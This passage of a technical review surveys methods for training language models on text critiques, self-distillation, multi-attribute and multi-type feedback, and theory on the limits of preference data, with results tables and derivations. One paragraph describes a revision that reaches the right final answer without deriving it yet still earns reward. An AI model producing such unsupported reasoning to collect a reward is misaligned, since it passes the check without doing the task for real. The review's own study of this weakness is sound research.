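with a weight of 0.2. Joshi and colleagues' model practiced a similar task. The attraction is that a failed attempt, which earns no reward, still comes with a paragraph of text to learn from. The trained model can also critique its own answers in use. On Knights and Knaves and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, a few rounds of this improved its answers before the benefit leveled off.

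### Why the first attempts set the baseline

As in ordinary reinforcement learning, the update subtracts an average reward, and the natural choice for revisions would be the average reward of the revisions. The trouble is that this average rises along with the critiques' success. Here is what happens with four attempts at a problem, all of which the model revises:

| First attempts right | Revisions right | Revision's reward minus the revisions' average | Revision's reward minus the first attempts' average |
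|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 for all | +0.75 for all |
| 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | +0.25 if right, −0.75 if wrong | +0.75 if right, −0.25 if wrong |
| 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 for all | 0 for all |
| 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 for all | 0 for all |

In the top row, every revision is correct, but the model still has much to learn about answering without critiques. Subtracting the revisions' average gives no update, while subtracting the first attempts' average gives a large one that shrinks only as the model learns to succeed unaided. Neither choice helps in the bottom row, where no revision is correct.

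The case in the top row, where all $N$ rewards are equal, is common. If each revision succeeds with probability $p_1$, it occurs with probability $p_1^N + (1-p_1)^N$. With eight revisions and a 90% success rate, it occurs on 43% of problems. In Song and colleagues' comparison, using the first attempts' average gave clearly better results on both logic puzzles and mathematics.

### Large gains on puzzles, small ones on mathematics

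The reward-only baseline was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a standard method that compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same problem. The figures below are all for a single attempt with no critique. DAPO and DeepMath are the two collections of math problems used for training.

| Test | Untrained | Reward only, one attempt | Reward only, two attempts with a critique between | Learning from revisions | Critique prediction |
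|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |

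On Knights and Knaves, accuracy more than doubled. On MATH500, with the same DAPO training problems, the gains were 2.2 and 4.1 points, or about 11 and 20 more problems out of 500. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, of which the reward-only model solved 1.7 on average and the models trained with critiques solved 2.6 and 2.5.

Some of the puzzle gains reflect a baseline that gave the same answer every time. In Shortest Path, the model has to find a route through a grid or answer "infeasible" if there is none. Song and colleagues observed that reward-only training ended with the model answering "infeasible" to every grid, so its score of 38.5% is probably the share of grids with no route. The gains were small in Binary Matrix, which asks for each cell's distance to the nearest zero. Rewarding both attempts was enough to reach 95.0%, and the two new methods added less than 3 points.

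Song and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on mathematics to differences between the training and test problems, whereas one generator produced all the puzzles of each kind. That seems right, but the critiques themselves also differed. Before any training, a critique raised the model's accuracy on MATH500 from 37.6% to 58.3% but made no difference on Binary Matrix and Shortest Path. Training on the mathematics critiques helped least even though they were the most helpful immediately, probably because they often fix an error specific to one solution. One published critique corrects an addition, which teaches the model little about the next problem, whereas the Shortest Path critique advises it to check all four directions from every cell, which applies to every grid.

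### Replacing the critique with one sentence

To test whether the content of the critiques mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each one with the sentence "Your previous answer was correct" or "Your previous answer was incorrect". They tried this on Knights and Knaves and on MATH500, both when the model learned from revisions and when it was rewarded for the two attempts.

Full critiques did better in every comparison but one. When training simply rewarded both attempts, the two kinds of message led to about the same first-attempt accuracy on Knights and Knaves. This makes sense, because the critique's content hardly matters without a method for carrying it over to the first attempt. Song and colleagues published these results only as curves, so exact figures for the differences aren't available.

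This experiment comes closest, of those so far, to a direct test of rich against binary feedback in reinforcement learning. Only the message changes, while the learner, problems, rewards and training method stay the same. But the experiment makes the binary message look especially weak, because the program that scores the answers already provides the same bit as a reward. Song and colleagues also ended the exchange after a correct answer in most of their experiments. If they did so here, the message was always "incorrect" and conveyed no more than a request for another attempt would have.

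### When right answers are rare

Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why rewards alone can be insufficient. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, reward-only learning needs on the order of $1/p$ attempts to determine how to update the model.

The argument is short. Pick any direction in which the model's parameters could change, and let $g$ be the slope of an attempt's log-probability in that direction. With a reward $R$ of 0 or 1, a single attempt contributes $Z = R\,g$ to the update. Failures contribute nothing, so

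$$\mathbb{E}[Z] = p\,\mathbb{E}[g\mid \text{success}], \qquad \mathbb{E}[Z^2] = p\,\mathbb{E}[g^2\mid \text{success}],$$

and the ratio of signal to noise is

$$\frac{|\mathbb{E}[Z]|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Z^2]}} = \sqrt{p}\;\frac{|\mathbb{E}[g\mid \text{success}]|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[g^2\mid \text{success}]}} \le \sqrt{p}.$$

Averaging over $n$ attempts improves this ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so $n$ has to be around $1/p$ for the signal to be detectable. The untrained model's success rate on Binary Matrix is 0.1%, so it would need about 1,000 attempts, and a group of eight would contain a right answer less than 1% of the time.

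This argument fits Binary Matrix, where reward-only training with one attempt got no further than 12.5%. It also fits MATH500, where the model started at 37.6% and had little to gain. It explains Knights and Knaves less well, since a model with a starting rate of 5.8% needs only about 17 attempts, or two or three groups, to succeed once. The argument also treats $p$ as fixed, so it describes the beginning of training, before the model starts to succeed and needs fewer attempts per success.

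Learning from revisions avoids the problem only if critiques make success more common, which they didn't at first on Binary Matrix. Critique prediction doesn't depend on success. Song and colleagues prove, under idealized conditions, that predicting critiques changes the model's internal representation in directions that rewards barely affect, but not that these changes raise accuracy.

### What the larger model contributed

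The main difficulty in interpreting the results is that a 235-billion-parameter model wrote the critiques for an 8-billion-parameter learner. Some of the gain may come from knowledge the larger model passed on through its critiques.

Two of the three critiques printed in the paper contain the complete answer. The Shortest Path critique lists every cell on the route, and the critique of the faulty addition gives the correct total. Replacing the critique in the one-sentence test removed both the explanation and the answer, so the test can't separate their effects.

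Critique prediction raises the same concern more directly, since it trains the small model to imitate text written by the large one. Song and colleagues present text feedback as an alternative to learning from a stronger model's solutions, which the strongest models can't do. To support that, they would need to test a critic no more capable than the learner. It would also help to compare their results with those of Llama trained to imitate Qwen's solutions to the same problems.

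The third printed critique, for a Knights and Knaves puzzle, offers only hints. The revision gives fourteen steps of general remarks about truth tables and elimination, then correctly identifies the knights and knaves without deriving the answer. It still counts as a success, so training makes that kind of reasoning more likely on the first attempt. Uesato and colleagues had found the same weakness in rewards for final answers, and critiques of the reasoning don't remove it when the reward depends only on the final answer.

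### SDPO: feedback without a stronger model

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, January 2026) introduced self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), which does not use the larger model. SDPO mostly uses feedback that a computer already produces, such as the error message from a crashed program.

In SDPO the model doesn't write a second attempt. It computes how likely each token of its original attempt would have been if the feedback $f$ had been in the prompt, and compares that with the original probability:

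$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

This number takes the place of the single advantage that ordinary training applies to the whole answer. With invented probabilities for the Genie answer, and feedback that Williams died in 2014, it might look like this:

| Word | Probability without the feedback | Probability with it | $A_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
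| alive | 0.60 | 0.06 | −2.3 |
| dead (possible in place of "alive") | 0.20 | 0.90 | +1.5 |

The name stays as likely as before and the false word becomes less likely, so SDPO uses the feedback to locate the error without anyone marking it. SDPO also adjusts the most likely alternatives at each position, which is why "dead" becomes more likely. This depends on how well the model uses the feedback. SDPO beat GRPO by more on larger models and did worse than GRPO on the small Qwen2.5-1.5B.

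On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO also worked without error messages, by using a correct answer from the same batch as feedback on the incorrect ones. Used this way on science questions and tool use, it averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO.

Hübotter and colleagues varied the feedback on the programming problems and measured accuracy after 60 training steps:

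| Feedback in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error message or failed test | 39.9% |
| A correct solution the model had found in another attempt | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the faulty attempt | 44.5% |

An error message alone was the least useful, and a correct solution alone was somewhat better. Combining them produced the large improvement. Another test averaged the token-level advantages into one number per answer, which removes credit assignment among tokens. This version still beat GRPO but did worse than full SDPO, so the richer feedback and the finer credit assignment both seemed to help.

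They also tried SDPO on single problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solves, where a binary reward provides no learning signal until the first success. On nine such problems, SDPO found a solution within 2,750 attempts in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the untrained model. The sample is small, but the result supports the argument that text can guide learning before any attempt has succeeded.

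### SDPO on problems outside its training data

The programming result has since come to look much weaker. Hübotter and colleagues trained and tested on the same 131 problems, holding back only half of each problem's test cases. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, split the problems themselves into a training half and a test half. These are the changes in accuracy on the unseen half after 200 training steps, in percentage points:

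| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO gained 17 to 18 points on the problems it had trained on, even when the test cases were new. It had evidently learned solutions to particular problems, and its programs for them also became less varied. Even on those problems, GRPO overtook SDPO on both Qwen models after about 160 steps, whereas the original comparison had stopped at around 80.

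The science and tool-use results held up better within each subject, where the two methods scored about the same (66.1% for SDPO and 67.0% for GRPO). But training on any one of the four sciences lowered SDPO's average accuracy on the other subjects by 7 to 17 points, while it slightly raised GRPO's. Training on tool use did not follow this pattern.

SDPO has done even worse on long mathematics problems. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), Qwen3-8B-Base's score fell to zero within 20 steps, and *STEPS* (2026) reports falling validation accuracy after trying more than 12 configurations of SDPO and a variant. The usual explanation is that SDPO makes words such as "wait" and "hmm" less likely, because a model with the solution in its prompt has no reason to hesitate. A model without the solution needs these words to catch its own mistakes. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning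 Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that suppressing expressions of uncertainty can substantially harm reasoning even when the model trains only on correct solutions.

These findings don't apply directly to Song and colleagues' methods, because Song and colleagues tested on new problems and kept the reward for right answers in the training objective, while SDPO leaves that reward out. A similar independent test of their results would still be useful.

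### A critique against a full solution

Critiques may work partly by revealing the answer, in which case a worked solution might do as well. Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared the two in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, using a method much like SDPO. The learner was Qwen3-1.7B, and the feedback was either a standard reference solution or a critique that followed the learner's steps. A 32-billion-parameter model with access to the reference solution wrote the critiques. It copied the learner's correct steps, replaced the first wrong one and continued to the answer, so both kinds of feedback contained a full solution.

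Averaged over 12 attempts per problem, accuracy was 19.7% with GRPO, 30.6% with the reference solution and 35.8% with the critique. The critique's 5-point lead over the reference solution is tentative because the test had only 30 problems and the researchers picked each method's best checkpoint by its score on those same problems.

The lead over GRPO may have little to do with feedback. The model judged the learner's attempts in Qwen's "thinking" mode, which produces long deliberation, while the learner ran without it. Adhinarta and colleagues studied a closely related setup with Qwen3-8B and found that accuracy without thinking rose from 19.3% to 33.1% with the right reference solution, to 33.2% with the solution to a different problem, and to 44.6% with no solution. The learner had learned to deliberate. This doesn't explain the difference between Kara and Ersoy's two kinds of feedback,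 since the judging model used thinking mode with both.

Their token-by-token analysis offers a reason for that difference. A reference solution is worded differently from the learner's, so it lowers the probability of the learner's correct steps as well as the wrong ones. The critique repeats the correct steps word for word, so it mainly lowers the probability of the tokens around the error. This result depended on small details of the critique's wording. When the critique approved a step without repeating it, the step became less likely, and when it quoted the wrong step before correcting it, the wrong step became more likely.

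### Would human critiques do the same?

People often quote a mistake before they correct it, or write only "this part is fine". Judging by Kara and Ersoy's analysis, ordinary human comments like these could mislead a model trained with a method like SDPO. They should do less harm when the model learns from revisions, because it writes a whole new answer and a program checks it.

Some evidence suggests that human critiques are at least good enough for a model to act on. In *RCoT* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT's accuracy on grade-school problems rose from 79.0% to 94.6% when people explained its mistakes, and to 86.3% when it was told only that its answer was wrong. With automatically generated feedback, accuracy was 82.0% with explanations and 80.0% without. The researchers prompted the model without training it, so these results show only how much a critique helps immediately.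 In Song and colleagues' results, that was a poor guide to how much it helps in training.

The larger obstacle is the number of attempts that would need comments. Song and colleagues used batches of 32 problems with eight attempts each, and their Shortest Path run lasted at least 616 steps, which makes about 158,000 first attempts. Joshi and colleagues' annotators got through roughly a dozen answers a day, including corrections and other tasks. At that rate, one person would need about 13,000 working days to comment on every attempt. Even if people commented only on the failures and worked several times faster, the work would far exceed most annotation budgets.

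A more realistic plan is to collect human critiques on a sample and train a model to supply the rest. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tested a similar plan, with a model acting as the expert. A reward model trained on the expert's written comments alone did as well as one that also had the expert's scores and deliberation, and both closed about 80% of the performance gap. People could then write comments without having to give consistent numerical scores. Song and colleagues expect real feedback to be noisier and more subjective than their simulated feedback, and to need filtering first.

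## Comparisons of feedback types on images and simulated control tasks

Two studies outside text reasoning tested whether richer feedback is better in general. One trained reward models for generated images, and the other trained them for simulated robots and cars. Software supplied the detailed feedback in both studies, so the results show what a model can learn from it, but not how well people would provide it.

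### Twelve attributes against one overall score

Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, expected finer feedback to produce better reward models for image generators, especially with few examples, but concluded that its superiority "is not automatic".

They used about 5,000 images that DALL-E and Stable Diffusion had generated from some 1,300 prompts. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for how well it suited a purpose, such as a phone background or a T-shirt. The researchers averaged these ratings and turned the average into "good" or "bad", which served as the coarse feedback. (The paper also counts rankings as coarse feedback, but the researchers didn't train a model on them.)

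The finer feedback came from AI models. PaLI, a Google model that answers questions about images, judged each image on eight qualities, including whether it was distorted, photorealistic or funny. Another system turned each prompt into questions and used them to check whether the image matched the prompt's objects, attributes, actions and relations. For the prompt "An owl family jumping around in the forest", it might check whether there are owls and whether they are jumping. Each image therefore had twelve yes-or-no labels.

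The coarse reward model was a small neural network that predicted "good" or "bad" from numerical summaries of the image and prompt. The fine-grained model worked in two stages. A similar network predicted the attributes $a_1,\dots,a_{12}$, and a linear rule combined them:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_{k=1}^{12} w_k a_k\Big).$$

The researchers fitted the weights $w_k$ to the same human ratings, so the fine-grained model had all the coarse model's training data plus twelve labels per image.

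It still did worse at telling good images from bad ones on new prompts. It also did worse for the same budget, assuming every label costs the same. Using all twelve attributes worked better than using the eight image qualities alone. The linear rule gave most weight to whether the image matched the prompt.

The two-stage design may explain the result, because the linear rule receives only twelve numbers. Two owl pictures with the same twelve values get the same score, even if people preferred one for its composition. The coarse model can use anything in the numerical summaries. Pala and colleagues' reward model for mathematics avoids this limit because it takes the full solution as input again, together with the error labels, before it scores a step.

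Collins and colleagues list the model's limited capacity as one possible explanation. PaLI's labels might also disagree with human judgments, averaging over different uses might hide what people wanted, or the attributes might add nothing. The first experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### What people thought of the chosen images

The coarse model's lead disappeared when people looked at the images each model favored. The researchers had both reward models score newly generated images and selected 194 pairs on which the models strongly disagreed. Three people judged each pair, with separate tasks for overall preference and for each of the eight image qualities. These are some of the results:

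| Question | Coarse model's choice | Fine-grained model's choice | Unsure | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better? | 25.6% | 24.9% | 49.5% | 52.7 |
| Which is more distorted? | 36.9% | 31.8% | 31.3% | 56.1 |
| Which is brighter? | 30.2% | 26.1% | 43.6% | 18.4 |
| Which is more photorealistic? | 31.1% | 31.4% | 37.5% | 19.4 |
| Which is funnier? | 0.5% | 0.9% | 98.6% | 12.8 |

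The overall preference was about 149 votes to 145. How well the models predicted held-out ratings was therefore a poor guide to which would pick better images.

A reliable annotator can still answer "unsure", for example when two pictures of a forest are equally unfunny. But those answers also take time, so dividing the seconds per answer by the share of definite answers gives about 33 seconds of work per usable judgment of brightness and 15 minutes per usable judgment of funniness.

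The assumption that every question takes equally long also overstated the time needed for finer feedback. The eight quality questions together took 186 seconds, only 3.5 times as long as the overall question. In the text studies, by contrast, marking errors took about as long as choosing between answers.

### A target with known attributes

Collins and colleagues then replaced the human ratings with "good" or "bad" ratings from a decision tree, which checked whether PaLI had labeled an image photorealistic, then visually compelling, then chaotic. This time the researchers knew which attributes mattered, and the labels matched the target by construction.

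A model trained on those three attributes predicted the verdict better than a model trained on the verdict alone. Adding the other image qualities made little difference. Using only the other qualities made the predictions much worse, although some partly substituted for the missing attributes, such as "captivating" for "visually compelling".

The attributes describe a whole image, so this experiment tests feedback on error types but not on error locations or corrections. Choosing the wrong categories is a risk for reasoning too. CH-Wang and colleagues' list of 19 reasons for disliking a passage had no entry for a conclusion that doesn't follow. A reward model trained only on those 19 labels would have trouble judging a proof, however carefully people applied them. However, what makes a calculation correct is easier to know in advance than what makes a picture appealing, so the first experiment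 may understate how well categories would work for mathematics.

### Six types of feedback computed from a known reward

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, worked with simulated control tasks in which the true reward is known. Six tasks involved making a simulated body move, one used a robot arm, and three involved driving. The researchers recorded policies at different stages of training and cut the recordings into segments of up to 50 steps. For each dataset they took 10,000 segments and computed six types of feedback:

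| Type | How the researchers generated it | What the reward model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Total reward of a segment, sorted into ten bands | To predict the rating |
| Comparison | The segment with more reward wins, with near-ties left out | To score the winner higher |
| Demonstration | An expert policy acts from a recorded starting point | To score it above random behavior |
| Correction | The expert does better than a recorded segment from the same starting point | To score the expert's version higher |
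| Description | Average reward of a cluster of similar states and actions | To predict that average |
| Descriptive preference | The cluster with the higher average reward wins | To score the winner higher |

A new policy then trained on the reward model's scores and never received the true reward.

To imitate human error, Metz and colleagues added random noise to the rewards before computing the feedback, with a parameter $\beta$ setting the amount. For ratings, the noise had a nominal standard deviation of $10\beta$, so $\beta = 0.1$ meant about one point on the ten-point scale. A comparison flipped only if the noise reversed the order of the two rewards, so mistakes occurred mostly in pairs with similar rewards, as one would expect from people. For demonstrations, they perturbed the recorded states and actions.

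Random errors like these partly average out over thousands of examples, but biases that annotators share do not. For example, Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers tended to miss more factual errors in assertive text. The simulation may therefore make all six feedback types look more reliable than they would be with real annotators.

### Why descriptions did best

Without noise, descriptions and descriptive preferences generally gave the best results, except on Swimmer, in which a jointed body moves through fluid, where demonstrations worked best. On three tasks, some types of feedback led to policies as good as the expert. On others, such as Swimmer and the four-legged Ant, policies did much worse than those trained with the true reward. Across the tasks, the other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons.

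Descriptions also tolerated noise best. Noise strongly affected them in only one locomotion task, Swimmer, where it improved the results. Reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final policy, particularly with corrections. The researchers suspect that the noise kept the reward model from becoming too confident about segments of nearly equal quality.

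A "description" here is the average true reward for a narrow set of situations and actions, given as a number rather than a written account of what went wrong. A rating or comparison covers up to 50 steps, and the reward model must infer which ones mattered. Descriptions largely remove that credit-assignment problem. Their closest counterpart in reasoning is an accurate score for every step, so their success supports step feedback more than it supports written critiques.

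People would struggle to supply such descriptions, as Metz and colleagues acknowledge. Each dataset contained 10,000 clusters of joint angles, speeds and motor commands, and an annotator would have to assign a number to each cluster. In their tests with smaller datasets, comparisons lost less performance than ratings and descriptions when there was little feedback. They caution that they computed the clusters and rating bands from the full dataset before removing examples, which may have put ratings and descriptions at a disadvantage.

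Corrections and demonstrations produced reward models that correlated less with the true reward. In both types, the preferred segment always came from an expert policy, so a reward model could learn to recognize the expert's typical behavior without learning what makes it successful. Such a reward model may still be good enough for training. In the Humanoid task, policies came close to the expert even though the learned rewards correlated weakly with the true reward. In Ant, highly correlated rewards produced disappointing policies. *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* found a similar mismatch in text.

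### What combining the types gained

Metz and colleagues also averaged the predictions of all six reward models, after putting them on a common scale. In a second version, they gave less weight to models with more uncertain predictions. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the combination matched the best single type. In Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than the average single type. The choice of types seems to matter, since in a preliminary experiment on HalfCheetah, every combination without corrections beat each of the types it combined.

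Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, replaced averaging with a single reward model trained on every type at once. For a reward function $R$ and feedback $\mathcal{D}^{(m)}$ of type $m$, they approximate

$$p(R\mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(R)\prod_m p(\mathcal{D}^{(m)}\mid R).$$

Each feedback type has its own formula for how likely a person would be to give it if $R$ were the true reward, so nobody has to convert ratings and comparisons to a common scale. The simulated feedback consisted of comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops (the moments when a supervisor halts the agent).

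On a scale where 0 is random behavior and 100 is a policy trained on the true reward, the joint method scored between 93.5 and 100 on four tasks. Averaging separate reward models scored between 47.3 and 94.1. However, the joint model received more feedback in total than a model trained on any one type. Baur and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with equal totals:

| Task | Best single type | All four types, more feedback | Best single type, equal total | All four types, equal total |
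|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84.1 | 100.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 95.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 52.9 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 95.3 | 74.5 | 46.3 |
| Lunar lander | 115.7 | 93.5 | 115.7 | 112.4 |

When the total amount of feedback was the same, using all four types never clearly beat the best single type, and on two grids it scored well below the best single type. Many of the grid scores have standard errors of around 10 points. Some pairs of types did better. Ratings combined with demonstrations scored 99.1 on the cliff grid and 88.2 on the sparse grid, more than any single type, but only 55.5 on the trap grid. Much of the original gain from combining all four types on the grids therefore seems to have come from using more feedback, although particular types can complement each other.

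Combining feedback types did protect against some unreliable feedback. On the cliff and sparse grids, the joint model kept at least 90% of its performance when the researchers corrupted the comparisons, ratings or stops, but only 38% to 50% when they corrupted the demonstrations. Each grid dataset had just one demonstration, so no others could offset the error.

### Marking the moment of failure

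Of these feedback types, stops most resemble marking the first wrong step in a reasoning chain. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested stops on small grids with a simulated teacher that had access to the true reward and made no mistakes. In a grid with pools of lava, randomly chosen stops led to better policies than randomly chosen comparisons. The stops clustered just before the agent entered the lava, whereas two random paths seldom differed in whether they touched it.

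Larian and colleagues found that, with only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out more reward functions than comparisons, corrections or stops did. Metz and colleagues had instead found comparisons relatively efficient when feedback was scarce. One likely reason for the difference is that the two studies' methods learn different things from a demonstration. Larian and colleagues treat the demonstrated action as at least as good as every alternative available then. Metz and colleagues' reward model learned only that a demonstration was better than random behavior, which discards most of the information in the expert's choices.

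Stops lost their advantage over comparisons when an algorithm selected the grids and the feedback to rule out as many wrong reward functions as possible. All four feedback types then led to nearly perfect policies on new grids. By analogy, a model might learn as much from a preference between two reasoning chains that differ only in one faulty step as from a mark on that step. But the algorithm could choose informative comparisons because it had access to the true reward. To build such a pair of reasoning chains, someone would first have to find the faulty step, and they could then mark it directly.

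## What can be proved about comparisons, corrections and step rewards

Alongside their simulations, Larian and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons reveal more about a reward than unlimited corrections do. Other researchers have proved results that seem to conflict with this: unlimited comparisons can leave a model far worse than it could be, one score for a whole chain of reasoning is nearly as good as a score for every step, and a finer scale of preference is never worse than a binary choice. These results depend on different assumptions, some of which fit language models much better than others.

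### A ranking doesn't show how much is at stake

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat a pretrained model as a fixed collection of strategies and assume that training changes only which strategy the model uses for each prompt. The model can't tell all prompts apart, so it has to use the same strategy on many of them.

Their smallest example has three problems and three strategies. These numbers fit it, with higher values for better answers:

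| Strategy | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |

The last column applies the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a strategy one point for every rival it beats on each problem. Earlier work showed that standard RLHF is equivalent to this rule, so a model that can't distinguish the three problems learns to use A for all of them. C would be better because it loses narrowly to A on two problems and beats A by a wide margin on the third, but the model can't learn this from comparisons that record only the winner.

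No algorithm can tell from the rankings alone which strategy is the right choice. If C were worth 0.1 on every problem, all the rankings would stay the same, but A would be the right choice. Marking each strategy as pass or fail at a threshold of 0.5 would distinguish the two cases, because C passes on three problems in the table and on none in the other case. Three pass-or-fail marks hold at most 3 bits per problem and a ranking of three strategies at most 2.6, so the marks help mainly because they record whether each strategy reaches a fixed value, which a ranking omits.

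The general theorem covers every training algorithm that sees only rankings, even if it has exact rankings for every prompt. For a model with $m$ strategies, there are always values consistent with the rankings for which

$$\frac{\text{value of the best model that training could reach}}{\text{value of the model trained on the rankings}} \;\ge\; c\,\sqrt{m},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The theorem requires far more prompts than the model can tell apart. The proof picks the values after the algorithm has made its choice. With 100 strategies it goes roughly like this:

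1. Divide the prompts into ten groups that look alike to the model. Such a division exists if there are enough prompts.
2. Let group 1 rank strategy 1 first, group 2 rank strategy 2 first, and so on, with the remaining strategies in a fixed order.
3. The algorithm sees these rankings and decides how often to use each strategy. It must use at least one of the ten favorites, say strategy 7, no more than 10% of the time.
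4. Now set the values. In group 7, strategy 7 is worth almost 1 and the others almost nothing. In every other group, each strategy is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings.

The trained model's average value is at most about 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019. Always using strategy 7 would give 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, nearly six times as much. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the factor is about 51.

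This is a worst case, with values chosen to defeat the algorithm, and nobody knows how many strategies a real model has. We therefore can't use the square root to predict what will happen in a particular training run. The three-problem example is more relevant in practice, because it is easy to imagine a strategy that often loses by a little and occasionally wins by a lot.

### Why careful habits can lose

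Zhao and colleagues think backtracking, in which a model flags a step as possibly wrong and tries again, is such a strategy. They had Gemini 2.0 Pro classify the backtracking in DeepSeek R1's answers, and the vast majority served no purpose. A model can seldom predict which check will catch a mistake, so it has to check often or risk missing one. On most problems the checks only make the answer longer, and a labeler comparing two correct answers may well prefer the shorter one.

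To test this, the researchers picked 50 mathematics and reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini, standing in for a human labeler, preferred the one without backtracking for a substantial majority of the questions, both when given InstructGPT's labeling instructions and when simply asked to choose the better response.

That result supports only half of the argument. Both answers were always correct, so backtracking couldn't make an answer more accurate, and preferring the shorter one was reasonable. In real preference data, some pairs would contain a correct answer that backtracks and a direct answer that is wrong. Whether comparisons discourage backtracking overall depends on how common those pairs are, which the study didn't measure. It also didn't train a model on the preferences.

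### How noisy choices reveal strength

Zhao and colleagues' main theorem assumes that labelers never make mistakes, which makes the problem harder because it removes information about how much better one answer is than the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the better answer more often when the difference is larger, so one can estimate the difference from how often they choose it.

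If the values in the three-problem example are Bradley-Terry scores, labelers prefer A to C only 52% of the time on problems 1 and 2, but prefer C to A 69% of the time on problem 3. Overall, C wins about 55% of its comparisons with A. It also has the highest average win rate, so RLHF now picks C, the best strategy.

This works only if the noise has the right form. Zhao and colleagues also consider labelers who choose an answer with probability proportional to its value:

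$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{u_1}{u_1+u_2}.$$

Values of 0.9 and 0.3 give 75%, but so do 0.009 and 0.003. Such choices can't show which prompts have a lot at stake, and the worst-case loss then grows in proportion to $m$ itself. (This bound is larger than the one for exact rankings because it drops the requirement that the values for each prompt add up to 1.)

With the more usual kind of noise, the worst case no longer depends on the number of strategies. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves that the Borda count loses at most a factor of

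$$\beta\,\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when voters follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to full rankings. Here $\beta$ sets how closely choices follow the values. At $\beta = 5$, an option that is better by the whole range of values wins 99.3% of its comparisons, and the bound is 5.1. A formula in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) puts RLHF's worst case at no less than about 3.5 for the same $\beta$. The voters in that work are people with different tastes, whereas Zhao and colleagues' voters are prompts, so their problem remains even if all labelers agree.

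Another remedy is to collect a few numerical scores alongside the comparisons. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting result showing that the worst-case loss stays below a constant if each voter gives a number of scores that grows only with $\log^2 m$, where $m$ is the number of strategies. This is much smaller than $m$ only when there are many strategies. With base-2 logarithms, $\log^2 m$ is about 44 for 100 strategies and 177 for 10,000, not counting the constant factor that the formula omits.

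### What "slightly better" adds

Labelers can also record how strong their preference is, although developers often discard this information. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Llama 3 team recorded four levels of preference, then merged the top two and discarded the comparisons at the bottom two.

Liu and colleagues turn each level into a number $Z$ between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for a tie and 0.75 for "slightly better". With $\Delta$ for the reward model's score of the first answer minus that of the second, the loss becomes

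$$-Z\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-Z)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

If $Z$ is always 0 or 1, this is the ordinary preference loss. The key assumption is that the grades are right on average, meaning that the mean of $Z$ for a pair equals the share of people who prefer the first answer.

Suppose 80% of people prefer the first answer. Here is how the labels could look on three scales:

| Scale | Possible labels for this pair | Variance |
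|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 (80%), 0 (20%) | 0.16 |
| With ties | 1 (60%), 0.5 (40%) | 0.06 |
| Five levels | 1 (20%), 0.75 (80%) | 0.01 |

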